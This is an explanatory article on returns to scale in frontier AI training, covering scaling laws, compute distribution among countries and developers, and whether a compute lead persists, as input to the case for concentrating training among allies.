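# Returns to scale in frontier AI training and the case for concentrating it among allies

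## What returns to scale means for a trained AI model

In economics, returns to scale describes how output changes when a producer multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. It matters for artificial intelligence because few organizations can assemble the computing power needed to train the most capable models. If a developer with twice the chips, data and staff gets more than twice the result, then dividing the world's chips among many developers yields less than concentrating them among a few. On this basis, some people argue for keeping the training of the most capable models in a few facilities in trusted allied countries.

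Compute here means the computing work that AI chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the stock of chips that does this work. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date.

### How a developer makes and runs a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Pre-training sets most of them. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. A training program measures how far off the prediction was, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, on thousands of chips working in step. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

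Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as solving math problems or fixing bugs in a program, often many times each. An automatic checker or a second model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering a user.

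A developer runs many experiments before it commits its chips to a final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that developers call some of this preparatory work "derisking runs". In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) write that the experimental work includes trial runs at various sizes, the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes), and whole models that the company never releases. They estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher than their share of spending.

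Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or do work. It competes with training for chips, but it can also partly replace training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can improve performance either by training a model with more compute or by using more compute each time the model runs. If the two can replace each other in this way, one would expect developers to divide compute roughly evenly between them. OpenAI's 2025 split fits that expectation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at about half research and training and half inference, with a larger research share the year before.

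All of this uses the same stock of chips. By the same estimate, OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A developer that doubles its stock can train a larger model, try more ideas, or serve more users with its existing model, but a chip assigned to one of these jobs is unavailable for the others until the job ends. More compute can therefore bring different advantages, and returns to scale may differ between them.

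### Three terms that are easy to confuse

In a made-up example, a laboratory with 10,000 chips and 100 researchers finds ten useful improvements to its models each year.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows by the same proportion. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips and 100 researchers finds 10 improvements a year, then doubles both inputs. If it now finds 20 improvements a year, returns to scale are constant. If it finds 23, they are increasing, and if it finds 17, they are decreasing. More generally, if output F depends on chips C and researchers L, returns are increasing when F(tC, tL) is greater than t × F(C, L) for t above one.

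Diminishing marginal returns concern increases in one input while the others stay fixed. If a lab keeps the same 100 researchers and adds chips in batches of 10,000, the first batch might bring 5.2 more improvements a year, the second 4.2 and the third 3.6. Each batch adds less than the one before because the same people have to think of experiments for more machines.

A producer has economies of scale when its average cost per unit falls as it makes more units. If a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and then $10 for each batch of answers it sells, the average cost per batch is $20 at 100 million batches and $11 at a billion, because the training cost is spread over more batches. Increasing returns to scale produce economies of scale if input prices stay the same, but economies of scale can also arise without increasing returns. For example, a developer that gets a bulk discount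 on chips pays less per unit of work even if twice the chips do exactly twice the work.

People often treat diminishing marginal returns as proof that size does not pay. That is a mistake, and the laboratory shows why. Its numbers come from the formula

F = 10 × C^0.6 × L^0.6

where C and L are multiples of the starting 10,000 chips and 100 researchers. Each exponent is below one, so more of either input alone brings less and less. But the exponents add up to 1.2, which is above one, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The laboratory has diminishing returns to chips and increasing returns to scale at the same time. It could also reach 23 improvements with its original 100 researchers, but it would need four times the chips to do so.

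The same formula applies to pooling. Two such laboratories working apart find ten improvements each, and if they merge all their chips and staff, they find 23. If the merger gives both sets of chips to one team of 100 and dismisses the other, the remaining team finds about 15, fewer than the two would find apart. But the separate laboratories produce 20 improvements between them only if they find different ones and share them. If they find the same ten in secret, half the effort is duplication. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on what the laboratories pool and how much rivals already learn from one another.

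Returns to scale are also harder to define for AI than for farms or factories because capability has no natural unit, such as tons of wheat. A claim that AI has increasing returns is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how output is measured. Suppose a developer multiplies every input by ten, and its model goes from 80% to 90% on an exam while its time horizon goes from one hour to twelve. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a stated probability.) Returns for this same model are sharply decreasing if output is measured in exam points but increasing if it is measured in hours. Scaling laws use yet another measure, the model's error, which these fitted formulas predict from the compute, data and model size used in training.

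### Few developers, few countries, few sites

"Concentration" can refer to the number of developers that train frontier models, the number of countries where the training happens, or the number of physical sites that house the chips. People often switch between these meanings when arguing about AI policy, though each number can change while the others stay the same.

The United States today shows that AI compute can be concentrated in a few countries without being concentrated at a few sites or under one dominant developer. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover five American-owned developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI, the largest by the median estimate, had less than a third of their combined compute, and its lead over Google DeepMind was well within the margin of error. The chips are also spread across many sites. *US dominates world's largest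 AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) covers more than sixty of the largest AI data centers, some of them still under construction in July 2026. Together they accounted for about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which suggests that most of it is at smaller sites.

Training could be concentrated in a few developers without being concentrated in a few countries or sites, for example if one company trained its models across linked data centers in ten allied states. Many developers could also share a few sites. This is closer to existing practice, since SpaceX rents part of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division. In principle, a single campus could house the training of every leading developer. Concentrating training at a few sites also limits it to a few host countries, because each site is in one country, but a few countries could host many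 sites.

"Few countries" can refer to where the chips are or where the developer is based. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* counts by the developer's country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database. Under this method, if an American company trained a model in Norway, the compute would count toward the American total even though the chips were in Norway.

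### Where the compute is

The most widely used figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the data, gives two reasons for caution. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity, although its compilers thought the overall distribution was representative. The location of a cluster also does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines from abroad.

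A newer estimate, published on October 27, 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to track where AI compute has gone since 2022. About 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

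The 75% figure adds up known clusters at one date, while the 72% figure tracks chips across borders over several years, so the gap between them doesn't show that the American share fell. If anything, the 78% for early 2026 suggests that it is growing. The Chinese total is less certain than the American one, partly because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

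These differences carry over into the ratios that writers quote. The May 2025 shares give an American advantage of 5 to 1, and the October 2026 shares give about 7 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1. The ratio between developers can be smaller than the ratio between countries. Parrack puts the advantage of one leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1.

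The companies that own AI compute also often differ from those that use it. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they need. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Most AI chips were used for other work, so a country's share of them is only a rough guide to its capacity for frontier training.

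America's allies hold little high-performance AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share below 5% in 2025. It finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic complex in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. So for now, frontier compute "among allies" means compute in the United States plus small additions elsewhere. However, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

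### The strategic argument

The case for concentrating frontier training among allies draws on several writers, who defend different parts of it. Put together, it has five premises.

1. More compute gives better models.
2. Pooled compute achieves more than the same compute divided up.
3. The resulting lead lasts.
4. The lead is valuable.
5. Keeping frontier training among allies preserves the lead better than the alternatives do.

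The conclusion is that frontier training should take place in a few facilities in trusted allied countries.

Proponents cite past results as evidence that compute and model quality are linked. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* observes that training compute and capability have been correlated for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude, but grants that nobody knows whether this will continue.

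The premise about pooling starts from the fact that no country now uses its chips as one block. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asks why China would be only three to six months behind if America has five times the compute. The first reason it gives is that both countries' chips are divided among many companies. On this view, a country that pooled its chips could get more out of the same hardware.

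How long a lead lasts depends on what it consists of. Parrack distinguishes an American research lead of a few months from a compute lead of several years, and regards the compute lead as the real advantage. Anthropic, which develops frontier models and has a commercial interest in the matter, describes a scenario for 2028 in which democracies hold a commanding lead. It says this outcome depends on acting early to tighten controls on the compute available to Chinese laboratories and to counter distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

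Writers who think the lead is valuable cite both wealth and security. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends on the compute available to run them, so a country with ten times the compute could put ten times as many to work. This is a claim about inference, and it could hold even if Chinese models were just as good. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that authoritarian governments with the lead would use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and would hide failures in ways that make catastrophic accidents more likely.

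The last premise is a comparison, so its strength depends on the alternatives. The United States could try to keep frontier training at home. Companies could build wherever power is available soonest, regardless of who governs there. Governments could also seek an arrangement that includes China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reject keeping training at home because, they argue, no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, favors exporting large numbers of chips to allies and points out that every chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies and their democratic partners.

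The premises also concern different kinds of concentration. The premise about pooling concerns developers, and also sites if the chips have to be close together. The comparison with the alternatives mainly concerns countries. *The Compute Coalition* calls for many democracies to host data centers, but does not call for developers to merge or for a handful of giant campuses. Someone could accept its case for an alliance and still think that pooling compute gains nothing, because a group of countries with most of the world's chips might keep its lead just by having more of them. Arguing that allies should also concentrate compute in a few facilities requires the premise about pooling or a separate reason to prefer fewer sites, such as security.

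## What ten times more training compute buys, and whether the advantage lasts

The strategic argument begins with the claim that more compute gives better models. Under pre-training scaling laws, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error that training can still remove, which looks modest. Whether 30% is a little or a lot, and whether a developer with less compute ever catches up, both depend on how one measures performance.

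### The scaling law

During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. No amount of training gets a model there, because text is partly unpredictable: a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" can continue in thousands of ways. The scaling law therefore splits the loss in two:

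L = A × C^(−α) + L0

C is training compute in FLOP. L0 is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute a developer adds. The other term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

Two papers made this method standard. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly, as a power of compute, when developers train larger models on more text. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so a developer with a given budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's group favored putting most of any new compute into size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that size and text should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about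 the best split.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a version of Hoffmann's law with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)).

Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so each absolute reduction is smaller than the last. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers the reducible loss from 0.85 to 0.60. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it from 0.14 to 0.10, and the total loss only from 1.84 to 1.80.

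These figures are sensitive to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues report that Kaplan's was 0.057. At that value, ten times the compute would remove only 12% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss would take about 190,000 times the compute. The law also covers only pre-training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more compute for initial training still improves models, but that gains increasingly come from what developers do afterwards.

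### From fewer errors to longer tasks

A 30% cut in reducible loss is hard to interpret, but one way to do so is to look at how long a task the model can finish.

Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each step wrong with probability ε. Assume that errors are independent of one another, that ε stays the same from start to finish, and that the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting all n steps right is then (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate q and taking logarithms gives

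n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. At a 50% success rate, a model with a 1% error rate per step can complete about 69 steps, and a model with a 0.5% error rate can complete about 138. At an 80% success rate, the same models can complete about 22 and 45 steps.

A model that gets 99.5% of single steps right can finish tasks twice as long as one that gets 99% right, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

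That is correct, but it doesn't make compute any more productive. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects the derivation to the scaling law. If the irreducible part of the loss is negligible, a model with loss L gets T tokens in a row right with probability e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is close to LT, so it is proportional to the reducible loss. Ten times the compute cuts both by 30%, and the task length grows by a factor of 1/0.70, or 1.43. The model that managed 69 steps now manages 99. Doubling the task length takes about 90 times the compute, the same as halving the error rate.

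Task length therefore rises exponentially over time only because compute does. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. With an exponent of 0.155, that growth lengthens tasks by only 28% a year. Task length would stop rising if compute stopped growing and methods stopped improving.

### What measured task lengths add

Measured time horizons have risen much faster than 28% a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon at 50% success on software tasks has doubled every seven months since 2019, which means it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

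Better methods explain part of the difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress (improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute). The paper tests this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. The horizon grew roughly as a fixed power of compute over about four orders of magnitude (close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales), though the line leveled off somewhat at the top.

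Their figures allow a rough estimate of that power. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, and they estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Together these imply a power of about 0.5, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods would make the horizon about three times as long. That is well above the 1.43 from the simple derivation, but even when output is measured by task length, it grows by a smaller factor than compute.

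The simple derivation probably falls short because its assumptions don't hold. Sinha and colleagues tested them with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

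The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. This affected larger models no less than smaller ones. Models that reason before answering didn't have the problem. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Much of the gain in task length came from a new way of using models rather than from a lower pre-training loss.

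The horizon figures also need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

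Time horizons are shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The growth rate since 2024 may also not last. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending, because developers can't keep expanding that share.

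### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by three authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that a developer that keeps outspending its rivals should eventually gain little from it if each tenfold increase in training compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares two developers that start with the same $1,000 budget and use the same kind of data. One spends $1,000 on each new model forever, and the paper calls its models "meek". The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both also benefit from progress they don't have to pay for. Each year, chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar, and better methods make each unit of compute worth 2.8 times as much. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.92, each year, while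 its rival's grows by a factor of 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14.

Putting both growth rates into the scaling law gives the gap in loss after t years, where R is the reducible loss that both had at the start:

Gap = R × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

After one year, the fixed-budget developer has 81% of its starting reducible loss left and its larger rival has 66%. The gap peaks at about 24 percentage points after about 3.3 years, when they have 50% and 26% left. It then shrinks to 22 points after five years, 10 after ten and 4 after fifteen. By year ten, the larger developer spends about 340,000 times as much on each model, but the gap is less than half its peak.

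The gap closes because the larger developer has little loss left to remove. By year ten it has less than 2% of its starting reducible loss, so further spending can barely help it. The smaller developer still has 12%, which shared progress keeps reducing.

Time in this model starts when the fixed budget last matched the frontier. The authors estimate that a $1,000 budget last did so in 2017. For a budget like GPT-2's, an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, they put the peak in the early to mid-2020s. With Kaplan's exponent, the peak comes only after about ten years. The exponent affects the peak's timing but not its height.

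Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run models to catch up faster. They use a conservative estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times larger in effect gets one trained with 100 times the compute, because Hoffmann's recipe increases the training text in proportion to the model's size.

Their evidence on actual models is mixed. They compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, with the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and the gap narrowed quickly. When they used model size as a stand-in for the training budget, the gap looked constant or growing. So the data support the claim that low-priced models catch up, but don't yet establish this for models trained on small budgets. A low-priced model may perform well because it was distilled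 from a much more expensive one.

A small gap in loss makes two models nearly indistinguishable on ordinary text. By the paper's formula, an ideal observer who accepts a 5% chance of error needs about 27 tokens to tell which model predicts the text better when their losses differ by 0.1, and about 265 when they differ by 0.01. But few tokens in ordinary text depend on, say, knowing arithmetic, so models with nearly equal losses can still differ in whether they have learned it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also leaves open whether its analysis applies when AI learns from reinforcement learning or from data that it generates itself, because such training no longer aims to imitate a fixed body of human text.

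### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, the same MIT group and new co-authors returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They found that whether developers converge depends more on how performance is measured than on AI itself. They consider any performance measure that never falls as effective compute rises, and study how the gap changes between two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates.

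If the measure has a ceiling, the gap between the two developers always shrinks to zero eventually, because both approach the same ceiling. The leader gets close to it first and then has little room to pull further ahead.

If the measure is unbounded, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. (The proof also requires that the measure's growth be reasonably regular.) For example, suppose one developer's effective compute grows 100-fold a year and the other's tenfold. After t years the first has gained 2t orders of magnitude and the second t. If the measure rises one point per order of magnitude, the gap is t points and widens every year. If the measure is instead the logarithm of the number of orders of magnitude, the gap is log(2t) − log(t) = log 2, which is constant. So the gap stays fixed for a measure that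 grows like log log C, and it can't close for one that grows faster.

Very few measures grow more slowly than log log C, which in base 10 is 1 when C is 10^10 and reaches 2 only when C is 10^100. So in practice, the developer with less compute will almost always be left behind on an unbounded measure that people care about.

The gap between two developers can therefore shrink on one measure while it grows on another. The table below applies the growth rates from the fixed-budget comparison to two developers that both start with a 10% error rate per step, on the assumption that errors fall in proportion to reducible loss. Task lengths come from the formula above.

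| Years | Error per step, fixed budget | Error per step, growing budget | Steps at 50% success, fixed budget | Steps at 50% success, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 20 | 53 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.17% | 57 | 414 |
| 15 | 0.42% | 0.022% | 166 | 3,200 |

Between year 5 and year 15, the gap in error rates falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.4, but the gap in task length grows from about 30 steps to about 3,000. Someone who checks an AI system's work every few steps would notice less and less difference between the two developers, even as the leader's advantage grows for anyone who wants to hand over a whole project.

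### Four measures put to the test

Chess is the clearest case because people and programs have competed at it for a long time. In a standard model of games, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A program 99 times as strong as the human champion wins 99% of their games, and one 9,999 times as strong wins 99.99%. Strength may keep rising with compute, but the win rate against people cannot pass 100%. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute doesn't help with that, though it still decides games between two programs. Strength might also stop rising if programs approach perfect play.

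Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. As compute increases, they typically follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits such curves to the best scores that developers reach after post-training at each level of training compute.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fits an S-curve to MMLU-Pro scores and finds that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone no longer leads to human-level AI. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, so the gains had to shrink toward zero however capable the models were. The curve shows only that MMLU-Pro will soon fail to distinguish between strong models.

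Evaluators can also miss a gap if they give every model the same small inference budget. Differences between frontier models often become clearer when the models can use more compute per task, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Error rates are also bounded, because they can't fall below zero. But engineers often count reliability in nines (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three), and the number of nines has no upper limit. It grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which is much faster than log log C. Each extra nine means cutting errors tenfold, and with an exponent of 0.155 that takes about 2.8 million times the effective compute. The developer with the growing budget would add a nine every 5.6 years and the fixed-budget developer every 10.9 years, so the first developer's lead in nines would keep growing indefinitely. The difference between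 three nines and four hardly matters for a writing assistant, but a system that runs unattended and takes thousands of actions a day would fail several times a day at three nines and once every few days at four.

Time horizon has no ceiling either. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this using METR's estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months. In their example, both developers start with the same model in March 2023. The frontier then follows METR's trend, while the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Under these assumptions, the frontier's horizon at the start of 2030 would be about 320 hours and the other developer's about 8. But on tasks that take a person one hour, the frontier would succeed about 99% of the time and the other developer about 86%. Fogelson and colleagues present these figures as stylized estimates, not forecasts.

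In the same calculation, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks is widest in late 2026, at about 34 percentage points. On four-hour tasks it peaks in early 2028, at about 47 points, and is still above 30 in 2030. For longer tasks, the gap rises and falls in the same way, but later. The smaller developer eventually catches up on tasks of any given length, but at any time it is far behind on some longer tasks.

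More inference compute raises the same issue. If a model makes many attempts and a checker picks out a correct one, the success rate approaches 100% and a larger budget helps less. Time horizon could in principle keep growing with inference compute, but so far Fogelson and colleagues see sharply diminishing returns. They leave open what happens when one developer has more compute for both training and inference, as a leading laboratory normally does.

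### Where the convergence argument stops applying

Some rewards go only to whoever is ahead. If a government awards a contract to the best model, a runner-up that scored 98.9% against the winner's 99.0% gets nothing. The leader can keep taking the whole prize even as the gap in scores shrinks toward zero. The convergence theorems don't cover such contests, because the outcome depends on both developers' performance rather than on one developer's compute alone. Conflicts between states can work the same way. An attacker who finds a flaw in a network one day before the defender does may gain as much as one who finds it a month before. But if chance plays a part and the better model wins only slightly more often, a shrinking gap does reduce its expected reward.

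Secrecy threatens convergence more directly. The fixed-budget developer advances only through progress shared with everyone else, and the model assumes that it receives all of this progress. Leading developers try to withhold some of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential details from helping its rivals advance faster.

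Suppose only part of each year's algorithmic progress leaks out, so that better methods give the fixed-budget developer a gain of 1.5 times a year (a made-up figure) while its rival still gains 2.8 times. The gap then peaks after 4.3 years instead of 3.3, at 44% of the starting reducible loss instead of 24%, and doesn't fall to half its peak until about year 13. Bounded measures still converge eventually, as long as some progress is shared. Algorithmic gains that grow with the scale of training would also widen the gap, without changing which measures converge.

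The delay before other developers catch up matters for policy even where convergence is certain. Gundlach and colleagues describe the years of large advantage as a "governance window", in which a few organizations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them, but can also accumulate power. The window's usefulness depends on the capability. If the danger lies in crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a lead only postpones the day when many developers can cross it, and restrictions on a rival's compute only delay that rival. The developer with more compute may keep its advantage where the danger depends on quantity or speed, such as how many networks an attacker can break into at once.

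The gap between developers can be measured in time, which has no upper limit, unlike an exam score. A developer that follows the frontier's path at 55% of its speed is 4.5 years behind after ten years and 9 years behind after twenty, even if its models' exam scores nearly match the frontier's by then.

The MIT comparison sets a fixed budget against an exponentially growing one, but a rival country is unlikely to keep its budget fixed. The American advantage over China in total compute has been between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1. Suppose a rival had equally good methods and always trained with one-seventh of the leader's compute. The leader's reducible loss would always be 26% lower than the rival's. Its models could handle tasks about 1.35 times as long by the simple derivation, or about 2.6 times as long with the exponent of roughly 0.5 that measured horizons suggest. Those ratios would stay constant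 as both countries' compute grew. The gap in exam scores would still close, but the gap in hours of work would still widen, because the same ratio between longer horizons is a larger difference in hours.

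## Why one training run spread over many copies favours size

A developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it has. With more chips, it can run more copies and also train a better model for every copy to use. This is the main argument for the second premise of the strategic case, that pooled compute achieves more than the same compute divided up. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked out the argument for Epoch AI in March 2025. They note that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes only a few dozen. They show that output grows faster than compute under two assumptions about how training and inference combine.

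### The derivation

Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it. The model's output, f(T, I), is the amount of work it does at a given quality, such as lines of working code.

The first assumption is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. Output is then linear in I:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the work that a model trained with T does per unit of inference compute.

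The second assumption is that training and inference can replace each other at a constant rate, c. A developer that trains with x times less compute can still get the same output if it uses x^c times more inference:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

With c = 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work. With c = 0.5, it needs only about three times as much, so training matters less.

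Because the second equation holds for any x, it also holds when x equals T. Training compute then shrinks to one unit, and its whole contribution appears as extra inference:

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

The last step uses the first assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Multiplying both kinds of compute by t multiplies output by t^(1+c), so returns are increasing for any c above zero. Doubling both quadruples output if c = 1 and multiplies it by about 2.8 if c = 0.5.

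Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the case of c = 1 with four models:

| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C has the same inference compute as A but twice the training compute, so each unit of inference compute produces twice as much. Model D combines the two changes and produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute. Staff and methods stay the same throughout, so the increasing returns come from compute alone.

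This is compatible with the scaling law's diminishing returns, because output here means work done, not loss. A model that makes somewhat fewer mistakes may need far fewer attempts, or much less reasoning, to finish a job. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that training and inference can substitute for each other in this way, but they still expect diminishing returns because they measure output by loss and benchmark scores.

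If the work includes making chips, the effect compounds. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, a fixed share of the chips trains AI and the rest produces more chips. Each time the chip stock and the training compute double, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^c, so a country that started with more chips would keep pulling further ahead. They describe many of the model's assumptions as unrealistic. For example, its chips never wear out.

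### How much inference a better model saves

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, 2023), which covers several ways of shifting compute between the two. A developer can "overtrain" a model, making it smaller than the scaling laws recommend and training it on more text. The developer can also prune a model by deleting the weights that matter least and retraining it, or let a weaker model make many attempts and keep the best one. The table gives the largest trade Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Dividing the change in inference compute by the change in training compute gives an average c.

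| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | +1.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning (largest models tested) | +0.7 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Search in the board game Hex, weak play | −1 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| Search in Hex, strong play | +1.6 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Many attempts, costly to check | −1 | +1.45 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | −3 | +6 | 2 |

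The value of c depends on which kind of compute a developer is trying to save. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect that saving one order of magnitude of either kind takes somewhat more than one of the other. For most tasks, they estimate that a developer has to add one to two orders of magnitude of training compute to save one of inference, which puts c between 0.5 and 1. For a developer that is short of training compute and makes up for it with inference, c is between 1 and 2. The lower range applies to a developer that already has a good model and is deciding whether to train a bigger one.

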